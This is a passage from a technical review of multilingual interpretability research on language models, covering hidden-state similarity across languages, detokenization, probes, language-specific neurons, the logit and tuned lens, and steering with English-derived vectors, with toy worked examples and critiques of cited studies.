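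The two Italian vectors have mean (0.5, 0.5, 2, 0), and the two Spanish vectors have mean (0.5, 0.5, 0, 2). Subtracting each language's mean from its own vectors turns both words for BOOK into (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and both words for LEMON into the opposite vector, (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The concept components were already the same in both languages, but the larger language components kept the translations far apart.

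Real hidden states also tend to have a large component that is nearly the same for every text. Adding a fifth number, 20, to each toy vector imitates this. The table gives the cosine of Italian "libro" with the other three words after each step:

| | Spanish libro | Italian limone | Spanish limón |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| With the shared component added | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
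| Then minus the mean of all four words | −0.6 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Or minus each language's own mean | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The second row resembles the figures from Tamo and colleagues. A cosine of 0.99 between translations is not strong evidence of shared meaning, because in this example a word with a different meaning in a different language scores 0.988. Tamo and colleagues compare each question only with its own translation, so their curves don't show how much of the 0.99 comes from meaning. Since the prompts are all exam questions, two unrelated ones would probably also have a high cosine. The rise and fall across layers still shows where the languages move closer together and where they move apart.

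The third row is closer to what Martins and Dunn did. Standardising the vectors within a layer removes what all sentences have in common and leaves the differences, including those between languages. The score for the two words for BOOK falls from 0.99 to −0.6.

The example also shows that a near-perfect result on the centroid test is possible even when content outweighs language. Italian "libro" has a cosine of 0.95 with the Italian mean and 0.11 with the Spanish one. If the language parts shrink to a quarter of their size, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), the two words for BOOK have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, while Italian "libro" and "limone" have a cosine of only 0.2. Content now affects the cosine more than language does, yet "libro" is still closer to the Italian mean (0.77) than to the Spanish one (0.52). All four words pass the centroid test in both versions.

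### Removing the language average in real models

The toy example assumes that each language adds its own fixed vector to every concept, as in the example Dumas and colleagues gave of a concept part plus a language part. Some methods for real models rely on the same assumption. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* runs translations of the same texts through a model and averages the hidden states for each language at each layer. It assumes that the mean of these averages over all languages contains only content, and subtracts that mean from each average to get a vector for the language alone. In the toy example, the mean over both languages is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1), and subtracting it removes the concept numbers, leaving (0, 0, 1, −1) for Italian and (0, 0, −1, 1) for Spanish.

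*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) averages the hidden states of a sentence's translations, which preserves the content and blurs the differences between languages. The results hardly changed when the researchers used six languages instead of four. English sentences were slightly more similar to their translations than to English paraphrases. The paraphrases provide a baseline for comparison, since a cosine similarity of 0.99 is hard to interpret on its own.

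### Language families in the vectors

If a separate part of the vector encodes language, that part might be similar for related languages. Rakshit and colleagues examined 38 Indo-European languages in twelve older models. They used 7,500 web sentences per language to estimate the distribution of each language's hidden states, then measured the difference between each pair of distributions, averaged over all layers. They built a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar languages, and compared it with a tree that linguists had built from cognates among the words for 170 concepts.

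The two largely agreed. XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder trained on 100 languages, separated the Romance languages from the Germanic ones. Hindi and Urdu were grouped together although they use different scripts, so shared letters can't fully explain the groupings. Some pairings were odd, such as Greek with Welsh. Among eight of the models, those with a better tree also tended to do better on a multilingual reasoning test (a rank correlation of 0.81), though this is a small sample. Because the distances are averaged over all layers, the trees don't show which layers the families appear in.

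In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for similar structure in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 4B. They studied all 28 pairs among four Germanic and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). For each pair, they took words that are single tokens in both languages, subtracted each word's vector from its translation's vector, and averaged the differences. The vectors were rows of the unembedding matrix, not hidden states, so this study doesn't compare layers either.

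If each language adds the same vector to every concept, the difference between two languages should point the same way for every concept. In the toy example, Spanish minus Italian is (0, 0, −2, 2) for both BOOK and LEMON. In the real models, the differences for most language pairs tended towards a shared direction, though less clearly for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. A word like "libro" contributes nothing to the direction from Italian to Spanish, because both languages use the same row and the difference is zero.

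To compare these directions with one another, Marinov and colleagues used an adjusted product in place of the ordinary one:

$$\langle a, b \rangle = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the unembedding rows, which records how their entries vary together. The adjustment shrinks directions in which tokens vary a lot, so that the directions for properties that can vary independently should be roughly perpendicular. Most pairs of directions with no language in common were close to perpendicular, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages.

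Within each family, the four languages formed a shape like a tetrahedron, with one language at each corner. The shape alone is weak evidence, since any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. Right angles are also common in spaces with many dimensions, as Marinov and colleagues acknowledge. The relative distances are more informative, because languages known to be more similar were closer together.

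### What distances leave out

Martins and Dunn's results come from a single model with about one billion parameters, while Tamo and colleagues used models with 7 to 32 billion. Model size may therefore explain part of the disagreement, along with how the vectors were prepared.

A sentence average also reveals little about any single word. Sakajo and colleagues write each hidden state as the sentence average plus the token's own deviation from it:

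$$h_i = \bar{h} + \delta_i$$

The cosine between two averages ignores each token's offset $\delta_i$ from its average. Jinghpaw and the other languages with little training text differed from English more than German or Chinese did in how the tokens within a sentence lie relative to one another, although the cosine between averages was close to 0.9 for all of them. Similarly, an Italian sentence about butter can lie near the Italian centroid whether or not the model has separated the two meanings of "burro" (butter in Italian, donkey in Spanish).

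Two vectors can also be close without the model using what they share. Marinov and colleagues added a language direction to a model's representation of a text. This raised the scores of words in that language, as expected, but had a limited effect on the text the model wrote. Similarly, a high cosine between "libro" and "livre" doesn't show that the model uses a shared concept. To test that, researchers copy a hidden state from one prompt into another and observe how the answer changes.

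## Classifiers and altered text: spelling, script and inflection

Other researchers follow individual word forms instead of averaging over whole sentences. Some train small classifiers to recover a property, such as tense, from a hidden state. Others alter the text, for instance by splitting a word in an unusual place or writing it in another alphabet, and see what changes inside the model. Most of this work is on English, and Romance languages appear only occasionally.

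### Assembling a word from its tokens

If a tokenizer splits French "livre" into "liv" and "re", the model can only combine the pieces at "re", the last token. Researchers call this step detokenization. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 after finding neurons (single numbers computed inside a layer) that responded to "Libertarian", which their tokenizer split into "Libert" and "arian". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) recounts this history.

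In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) measured at which layers Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, combines the pieces of a word. They split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces like "ca" and "ts". At each layer they found the entry in the embedding table that best matched the hidden state of the last piece. At layer 15 the best match was the original word more than 80% of the time. When they introduced typos instead, the figure was about 40%.

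Words without a token of their own have no vocabulary entry to match. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. The model produced the right word 64% of the time with states from layers 5 to 7. For 23% of the words, it failed with states from every layer.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found that the separate pieces of a word also become harder to recover. They trained classifiers on two Llama models to identify, from a single hidden state, the token at that position or one of its neighbours. At the last token of a multi-token word such as "northeastern" (split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern"), accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, even for the token itself. Other tokens did not show this drop. Feucht and colleagues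 call the effect erasure, but the information may still be present in a form the classifiers cannot decode. Kaplan and colleagues found that the model can often still spell out the whole word from that one hidden state.

Later work has traced the start of the process to a single layer. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split English words in two and compared the last piece's hidden state near the end of Llama 2 7B with that of the unsplit word. Some splits matched the whole word far better than others, and a split between stem and ending was not always the better one. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted nearly the same next words as after "advanced". After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft", as if the "d" had begun a new word.

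To find out which part of the model combines the pieces of a split word, Busigin and Pinter paired splits that share a piece. The model represents "poor" well when it receives "po" + "or", but represents "error" badly when it receives "err" + "or". The last piece is the same, so the difference must come from the first. Copying the output of attention from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap at the model's second layer, more than at any other. When the first piece was the same, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the output of attention closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the feed-forward step, the transformation that follows attention, closed 53%. Attention thus brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward step combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in twelve models, spread over one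 to ten layers depending on how a model encodes the position of its tokens.

Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about how the feed-forward step works. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that it retrieves words from an internal lexicon. When they removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers, they could recover only 18% of words instead of 85%. Busigin and Pinter reject the lookup account because making the feed-forward output larger or smaller changed the result smoothly, without a threshold. This argument seems weak, since shrinking a vector would have a gradual effect even if the model had looked that vector up. Kaplan and colleagues also call their lexicon "soft", meaning it combines several vectors, so the two accounts may not differ much.

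There is less evidence for languages other than English. Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B new vocabulary entries for Arabic words, built from the hidden states of each word's last token. The model predicted the new entries about as often as it had predicted the words' first tokens (40% against 41%). *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that further training improved how early layers assemble Arabic and German words but left Chinese words more fragmented. If Italian works like English, a model that receives the Italian word for butterfly as "far" + "falla" has no usable representation of the whole word until a few layers in, so comparing it with Spanish "mariposa" in earlier layers would compare fragments.

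### Probes and control tests

The classifiers that Feucht and colleagues trained are called probes. To build one, researchers collect hidden states with known labels, fit a classifier to some of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and picks the label with the highest score. A non-linear probe adds an intermediate step, so it can learn more complicated patterns.

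High accuracy can be misleading, because a probe may simply memorise which word has which label. If the training data mark Italian "parlo" (I speak) as first person, the probe can recognise "parlo" in a new sentence and give the right answer, even if the model does not represent grammatical person at all. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in 2019. Researchers give each word form an arbitrary label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and train an identical probe on those labels. Grammar can't help with arbitrary labels, so any success comes from memorising words. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity:

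$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on arbitrary labels}$$

Related languages make it harder to know what a probe has learned. Here are two verbs in three languages:

| | Italian | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| I speak | parlo | hablo | parle |
| she speaks | parla | habla | parle |
| I sing | canto | canto | chante |
| she sings | canta | canta | chante |

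Italian "parlo", Spanish "hablo" and French "parle" can all mean "I speak", but only "parlo" and "parle" are cognates. A probe for grammatical person could do well in Italian and Spanish by relying on a final "-o", although "libro" (book) ends in "-o" too. In French it would need context, because "parle" can also mean "she speaks". A probe for the dictionary form would have to group "parlo" with "parla", but its training would not require it to group either with "hablo", which has a different dictionary form. To test for a shared concept SPEAK, researchers would need to train a probe on some languages and test it on another.

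### Dictionary form and inflection across layers

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes at every layer of 25 models, from BERT, an early encoder, to Llama 3.1 8B. They used sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish, one language at a time. One probe predicted a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and another predicted its inflection, such as past tense or plural. For words split into several tokens, they used the last token.

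Linear probes for inflection were about 90 to 100% accurate at every layer in English. They exceeded 90% at most layers in Chinese, German, French and Russian, and reached 80 to 90% in Turkish. Accuracy for a word's dictionary form started at 80 to 100% in English and fell with depth, most steeply in encoders such as BERT. In Turkish it dropped from 95% to 25%, but in Russian and Chinese it was 60 to 80% in the later layers.

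In the control test, selectivity for inflection was 0.4 to 0.6, so the probes had learned much more than a list of words. Selectivity for the dictionary form was close to zero at every depth, meaning that a probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. The early layers therefore identify each word form but do not necessarily represent "walk" and "walked" as related. The later fall in accuracy shows that word forms become harder to identify, not necessarily that the model loses their meaning.

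Li and Subramani conclude that the dictionary form becomes "increasingly non-linear" with depth. But non-linear probes were only slightly more accurate than linear ones at most layers, and less selective, so some of the extra accuracy came from memorising. They acknowledge that the gap between the two tasks may also exist because there are far more dictionary forms than inflectional categories. Most errors involved rare words.

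The French result suggests that the ending of "parle" would stay readable throughout a model's layers, and the same may well be true of Italian and Spanish endings. The result doesn't establish that a model represents "first person" the same way in all three languages, although Brinkmann and colleagues have reported grammatical features that very different languages share.

### Neurons associated with a language

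Other researchers look for neurons that distinguish one language from another. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) asked whether such neurons respond to a language itself or to how it is written. They studied Llama models with one and eight billion parameters and Gemma models with two and nine billion.

To find the neurons, they used a measure that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each neuron and each language $k$, they counted the share of tokens, $P_k$, on which the neuron's activation was above zero. They then rescaled these shares to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy, which is low when most of the activity belongs to one language and high when it is spread evenly:

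$$p_k = \frac{P_k}{\sum_l P_l}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

With three languages and invented numbers, the calculation gives:

| Neuron | Italian | Spanish | Hindi | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

Neuron A is mostly active on Hindi, B on the two Romance languages, and C on all three equally. Verma and colleagues discarded neurons that were rarely active in any language and kept the 1% with the lowest entropy. They assigned each remaining neuron to every language in which its activity exceeded a threshold, so one neuron could belong to several languages. They applied a similar method to the features of sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few recognisable parts.

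This selection excludes neurons like C. A neuron that responded to BOOK in every language would have high entropy and would probably also be active too rarely to qualify. The study therefore describes how models mark languages but can't show whether they share concepts across languages.

### Changing the script and shuffling the words

Verma and colleagues transcribed the same sentences into Latin letters (romanised them) for languages including Hindi, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, once with accents and other marks on the letters and once without. They repeated the selection on each version and compared the neurons selected before and after romanisation by Jaccard similarity. This is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, and it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

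The similarity between original and romanised text was typically below 0.3, and between romanised text and English it was close to zero. Only Spanish, which already uses Latin letters, scored higher. Even the two romanised versions of Hindi, with and without marks, had low similarity to each other. In the smallest Llama model, which has 16 layers, the similarity for neurons peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9. For sparse autoencoder features, it was low at every layer.

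Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. The similarity often exceeded 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and languages written in Cyrillic. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a program that shuffles at spaces would barely change their text, which may partly explain their high scores. In several languages written in Latin script, the sparse autoencoder features changed more, but the neurons stayed fairly stable. Verma and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons depend mainly on which tokens appear, not on grammar.

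However, part of the script effect may come from the selection method. Romanising English changes almost nothing, yet the study lists neurons that counted as English before romanisation but not after. The entropy used to select a neuron depends on its activity in all the languages, so once Hindi and Russian are also in Latin letters, a neuron that responds to those letters is active in every language and no longer qualifies. This would also push the overlap between romanised text and English towards zero, regardless of how the model processes the text.

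Verma and colleagues also argue that the separation does not come from a failure to understand romanised text. They had the models translate into English and scored the results against reference translations with BERTScore, where higher is better:

| Language | Llama 3 8B, original script | Llama 3 8B, romanised | Gemma 2 9B, original script | Gemma 2 9B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
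| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The argument holds for Russian but hardly for Japanese, which both models translate very poorly once it is romanised. The overlap between scripts also rose from about 0.11 in the smallest Llama model to about 0.25 in the 8B model, which is still low, but it could be higher in much larger models.

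Verma and colleagues tried to predict properties of languages from single neurons or features at each depth. They could predict language family from the early layers, but properties of the sound system mainly from the deepest ones. Neurons selected for both the original and the romanised text predicted these properties best. However, the scores are averages of the best result in each group of properties, and with many neurons to choose from, some will score well by chance. The study's comparison with other selected neurons does not rule this out, whereas a comparison with arbitrary labels would.

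### Cognates in one script and in two

Italian, Spanish and French share an alphabet, and Verma and colleagues report considerable overlap between the neurons of languages that share a script. Many of the neurons active for Italian "notte" (night) are therefore probably also active for Spanish "noche", however the model represents their meaning, so similar activity for such a pair of words is weak evidence for a shared concept.

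Spanish "noche" and Russian "ночь" also mean night and descend from one ancient word, but they have no letters or tokens in common. If their hidden states become similar, the shared embeddings described earlier cannot be the reason. The script study suggests that the language-marking parts of their hidden states would remain far apart, which can hide a shared concept, as in the toy example. Writing the Russian word as "noch" makes the resemblance visible to a reader, but in the model it would probably activate a third set of neurons, distinct from both the usual Russian ones and those of a language normally written in Latin letters. Saji and colleagues have nevertheless found romanised forms in the intermediate layers of models processing other scripts.

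### Readable information and used information

A probe can detect a property in a hidden state even if the model never uses it. Li and Subramani added a vector to the hidden states of words like "jumped" to change the past tense to the "-ing" form, and in most models their probe then classified the words as "-ing" forms. They measured the change with the probe itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have written "jumping".

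Verma and colleagues tested use more directly by replacing the activity of selected neurons with their average activity in another language, exchanging English and Hindi. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The table gives perplexity after the replacement divided by perplexity before it, so 1 means no change:

| Text and neurons replaced | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
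|---|---|---|---|
| English, selected only before romanisation | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| English, selected before and after | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Hindi, selected only before romanisation | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| Hindi, selected before and after | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |

The model had often switched from Hindi to English, so the 0.31 is not an improvement. In the Llama models, the neurons selected in both scripts mattered little, although they best predicted the properties of languages. The paper's main text states that neurons stable across scripts are necessary for generating text, but its appendix concludes that representations not tied to a script are not important for this. The Llama figures favour the appendix's conclusion. The Gemma results are hard to interpret, since in a related test on that model, switching off randomly chosen neurons multiplied perplexity by 0.15 to 3.15.

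*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models use the words they assemble. Yang and colleagues gave three models English multiple-choice questions with each letter as a separate token and no spaces. Gemma 2 9B lost only 4 to 8 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B lost 31 to 36. At each layer, they checked whether the original tokens were among the five best matches for at least one letter's hidden state. At Gemma's best layer, about 96% of the original tokens were.

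They then removed from the letters' hidden states the component that pointed towards the original word. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in an early layer, but hardly at all when they started in a late one. In Llama 3.2 3B, only about a quarter of the words were readable in the early layers, yet the model depended on them. Most became readable later, when removing them made little difference to the answers.

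## Reading intermediate layers as words

The logit lens turns a hidden state into words using the model's own vocabulary. It needs no labels or training, unlike a probe, which can return only the labels its designers chose, such as "past tense" or "plural". Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens in 2024 to test whether Llama 2 processes other languages by way of English, and most later work on that question either extends their method or disputes it.

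### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix $U$ and the softmax function after every layer $j$:

$$p^{(j)} = \text{softmax}\left(U \cdot \text{norm}\left(h_n^{(j)}\right)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the position being studied, usually the last in the prompt, and "norm" is the rescaling the model applies to a hidden state before the unembedding. Researchers run the model once, save the hidden state at position $n$ after each layer, apply the formula to each saved state, and record the most probable token or the probabilities of particular words.

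The method assumes that the middle layers represent words in the same directions as the last layer. Training does not enforce this, and in the early layers the top tokens are usually meaningless. Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023, which first passes the hidden state through an adjustment fitted separately for each layer:

$$p_{\text{tuned}}^{(j)} = \text{softmax}\left(U \cdot \text{norm}\left(A_j h_n^{(j)} + b_j\right)\right)$$

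Researchers choose the matrix $A_j$ and the vector $b_j$ so that, over a large sample of text, the adjusted state gives nearly the same predictions as the last layer. The tuned lens therefore estimates the model's final prediction, while the logit lens shows which words the unadjusted state already makes likely.

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason. Suppose a model's middle layers point to English "flower" whenever it is about to write the Chinese equivalent, 花. The tuned lens would learn to convert "flower" into 花, and the results would not show the English phase.

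### From "fleur" to 花

Wendler and colleagues wrote prompts with an obvious next word that belonged to only one language. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" (flower) and stops where the Chinese word should begin. Llama 2 correctly continues with 花. But in the middle layers, the logit lens gives the English word "flower", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

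Two other tasks asked the model to repeat a word and to fill the gap in a definition. For Chinese, the researchers used words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probability of each directly. For German, French and Russian, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. For example, the probability of English "flower" is the sum of the probabilities of "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower".

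In the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the predictions | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be about 15 bits, so 14 bits means the lens gives almost no specific prediction in the first half of the model. The English word then becomes much more probable as the entropy falls, and the Chinese word overtakes it only near the end of the model.

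The two smaller Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B behaved similarly. Results were also similar for German, French and Russian, even when the model only had to repeat a word. The one exception was repeating Chinese words, where the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the detour through English is weaker when a language has a single token for the whole word, as it did for all their Chinese words but not for most of their Russian ones. If so, English might be less prominent in the intermediate layers for common Italian and Spanish words with their own tokens than for rare ones.

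Their Estonian results don't fit this explanation, though. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet in the repetition task Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese did. When translating, the model did go through English first.

### Token energy

The last column but one in the table describes how much of a hidden state bears on the next word at all. Wendler and colleagues call this the token energy, $E$, and calculate it from the cosines between the hidden state $h$ and the rows $u_t$ of the unembedding matrix:

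$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean over } t \text{ of } \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean over } t, t' \text{ of } \cos^2(u_t, u_{t'})}$$

The numerator is high when the hidden state lies close to the tokens' directions. The denominator measures the same closeness among the tokens themselves. An energy of 1, or 100%, means the hidden state is as close to the tokens as a typical token is.

At 20%, most of a middle-layer vector has little effect on the logit lens. That part may still affect the model's output, because later layers can use it. It could contain the surrounding context or the instruction to answer in Chinese.

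### A concept space that leans towards English

In Wendler and colleagues' interpretation of the phases, the early layers combine tokens into words and larger units, the middle layers represent a concept with a bias towards English, and the last layers turn the concept into a word of the target language and discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token. On this reading, English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

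A toy example, which simplifies a sketch in their paper, shows how this could work. Each vector has three invented numbers: one for the concept FLOWER, one for language (positive for English, negative for Chinese) and one for everything else. The vocabulary has two tokens, "flower" at (2, 1, 0) and 花 at (1, −1, 0). The English token has the larger concept number. Without the rescaling step, the scores are:

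| Layers | Hidden state | Score of "flower" | Score of 花 | Probability of "flower" | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | (0, 0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| middle | (3, 0, 10) | 6 | 3 | 95% | 31% |
| late | (3, −3, 0) | 3 | 6 | 5% | 100% |

The middle state has a language number of zero, yet the lens gives English a 95% probability. A high score for an English word therefore does not prove that the model has translated anything into English.

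Low token energy does not rule out a literal translation step. A model that had translated "fleur" into English might have the middle state (3, 3, 10). The lens would again put "flower" first, and the token energy would be 35%, close to the 31% above. Low token energy shows that the vector contains much more than a word, but the additional information could accompany a translated word. The phases in Llama 2 fit a literal translation step nearly as well as they fit a concept space with an English bias.

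### Which words the experiment left out

Wendler and colleagues left out words such as French "photographier", which begins with the same token as "photograph", because the lens can't attribute a shared token to one language. This excluded the cognates that look most like English, so the study can't show whether the model processes them the same way as other words.

The rule seems to have applied only to words the model had to produce. The paper lists 118 French words for translation from French into Chinese, but only 57 for translation from Chinese into French. Some close cognates may therefore have been used as inputs, though the paper doesn't report results for them separately.

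A Romance pivot language would raise the same difficulty. If a model were about to write Spanish "libro" and the lens returned "libro" in a middle layer, the token could be Spanish or Italian. No prompt would resolve this, because both words share one row of the unembedding matrix.

The method can also miss forms that researchers didn't think to count, such as the romanised spellings that Saji and colleagues found in intermediate layers. For Chinese, Wendler and colleagues tracked only the Chinese word and the English one, so a romanised spelling like "hua" for 花 would count as neither.

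### Ordinary text and other dominant languages

Word lists are an artificial setting, and Llama 2 is only one family of models. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to ordinary text. The paper's name for the shared space, "semantic hub", comes from neuroscience, where some researchers believe that a region of the temporal lobe combines meanings from sight, hearing and other senses.

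They first measured the cosine similarity between 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, then subtracted the average similarity between mismatched sentences. Translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for two Llama models, for Baichuan 2, which was trained mostly on Chinese text, and for BLOOM, whose training text was more evenly mixed.

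Wu and colleagues then gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 passages from the Chinese Wikipedia. At each layer they compared the probability of the actual next word with that of its English translation. Neither was readable in the early layers. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, the English word was more probable. They kept only positions where the next token was a complete Chinese word with a dictionary translation, so the result describes only that subset of the text.

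To compare whole languages, they also estimated which language a layer's predictions belonged to. For each token $t$, they worked out from large text collections how strongly it indicates language $k$, and weighted this by the lens probability $p^{(j)}(t)$:

$$P(k \mid h) \propto \sum_t P(k \mid t) \, p^{(j)}(t)$$

English dominated the middle layers of the Llama models even when the input was Chinese, while Chinese dominated those of Baichuan 2 even when the input was English. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language, and its top tokens in the middle layers were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning.

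The contrast between Baichuan 2 and Llama suggests that the pivot language depends on the training text, not on anything special about English. BLOOM is more relevant to whether languages share concepts. Its representations of translations were close together in the middle layers even though the lens could not decode any language there, so a model can apparently have a common space for several languages without using one of them as a pivot.

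The formula would be hard to apply to Romance languages. If "libro" is equally common in Italian and Spanish text, it counts half for each, so a model representing the Spanish word would appear split between the two languages. This problem rarely arises with Chinese and English, which share few tokens, so they are a convenient but unrepresentative pair.

English words also appeared when the models processed code and arithmetic. When Llama 2 processed a Python list, the lens often returned "and" after a comma, where the program required the next item. In sums such as "4=1+", English number words and digits were about equally probable in Llama 3 until around layer 25, after which the digits became more probable. Both examples fit the idea that English tokens are simply the nearest labels for many kinds of content.

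### Content words and function words

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied whole sentences rather than single translated nouns. They prompted four larger models to write 720 sentences each, working with French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For every word, they collected the English words that the logit lens returned at intermediate layers. GPT-4o then graded from 1 to 5 how well the best of these matched the word the model wrote. A word counted as routed through English if its grade was at least 4, which meant a close synonym.

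In one example, Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly on the water. The lens returned "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English equivalents for "du" and "le". "Lac" and "lake" both come from Latin "lacus", and their similar spelling evidently did not stop the English form from appearing first.

The models differed a good deal. These are the shares of Mandarin words that the researchers counted as routed through English:

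| Model | Mandarin words routed through English |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 41% |

Aya 23, which Cohere trained on 23 languages, had the lowest share. Schut and colleagues suggest that more multilingual training reduces the reliance on English, and that model size may matter too. The four models differ in both respects, so comparing them can't separate these effects. The grading was also lenient. For example, the instructions to GPT-4o count "how" as a match for Dutch "waarop" (on which). Because there is also no chance rate for comparison, the percentages are more useful for ranking the models than as absolute figures.

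Nouns and verbs most often appeared in English in the intermediate layers. In Aya 23 and Llama 3.1, prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose meaningful words in a space close to English and handle the rest in the language of the text. Another explanation is that a French article depends on the gender of the next noun and has no good English counterpart, so an English-like representation is less useful. Either way, the finding suggests that models may process grammar and word choice differently. For an Italian plural such as "libri", the lens could return "book" or "books" in the middle layers, but this would reveal little about where the model determines the ending "-i".

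Words spelled the same in two languages need separate treatment. Dutch and English share "water", and French and English share "animal", "fruit", "menu" and "table". If the lens returns "animal" before the model writes French "animal", the model may have gone through English, or it may have reached the French word early. Schut and colleagues mark such words as a separate portion of each result because the method can't distinguish the two cases.

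In their list of about 75 test words, about 15 French words are spelled the same as in English. They count no German words as identical, presumably because German capitalises its nouns, although the list contains "Hand", "Bus" and "Film". If they applied the same rule to the sentences that the models wrote, part of the routing they report for German is as ambiguous as it is for French "animal".

### Steering with English words

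Hidden states that resemble English words might still be a side effect that the model does not use. To check, both groups changed the hidden states and observed the text. This technique, called steering, adds a vector such as

$$v = h(\text{love}) - h(\text{hate})$$

to the hidden states at some layer, so that the text moves towards the first topic and away from the second.

Wu and colleagues steered Llama models towards positive or negative continuations of 1,000 Spanish text openings, using vectors built from either English "Good" and "Bad" or Spanish "Bueno" and "Malo". The English words worked about as well as the Spanish ones, and sometimes better. When they steered Llama 2 towards negative text, the English words lowered the average sentiment score from 0.144 to 0.097, while the Spanish words lowered it only to 0.143. Fluency barely changed. The difference is modest, but it shows that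 a vector computed from English can influence Spanish output.

Schut and colleagues steered their models towards topics such as animals and counted how often the target word appeared in the resulting sentence. Steering vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing French or Dutch. They argue that vectors from every language should work equally well if the concept space is universal, so they reject the conclusion of Wendler and colleagues.

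The two positions are closer than this suggests. English vectors would work better if the concept space leaned towards English, but also if the space were fully shared and the model represented English words more precisely because it had seen more of them. Only in the second case would the advantage come from noise rather than location, and the experiment does not test for that. Topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which suggests a large common part and a part specific to each language.

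Another of their experiments points the same way. They mixed the hidden state for "the capital of Canada" with the state for its Dutch equivalent, in varying proportions:

$$\alpha \, h(\text{Dutch}) + (1 - \alpha) \, h(\text{English})$$

If each state is the sum of a part for OTTAWA and a part for the language, the mixture preserves the first part for any $\alpha$. Accuracy over many countries stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, and the models tended to answer in English. This result fits Dumas and colleagues' proposal that states are sums of concept and language parts. However, Ottawa is spelled the same in both languages, and for such names the mixture would preserve the answer's spelling as well as its meaning.

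### Three estimates from the same hidden states

By 2026, researchers had used several methods to find a model's intermediate language, usually one per study. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with a distance-based classifier on up to 12 models and 27 languages. Most of the models have seven to nine billion parameters.

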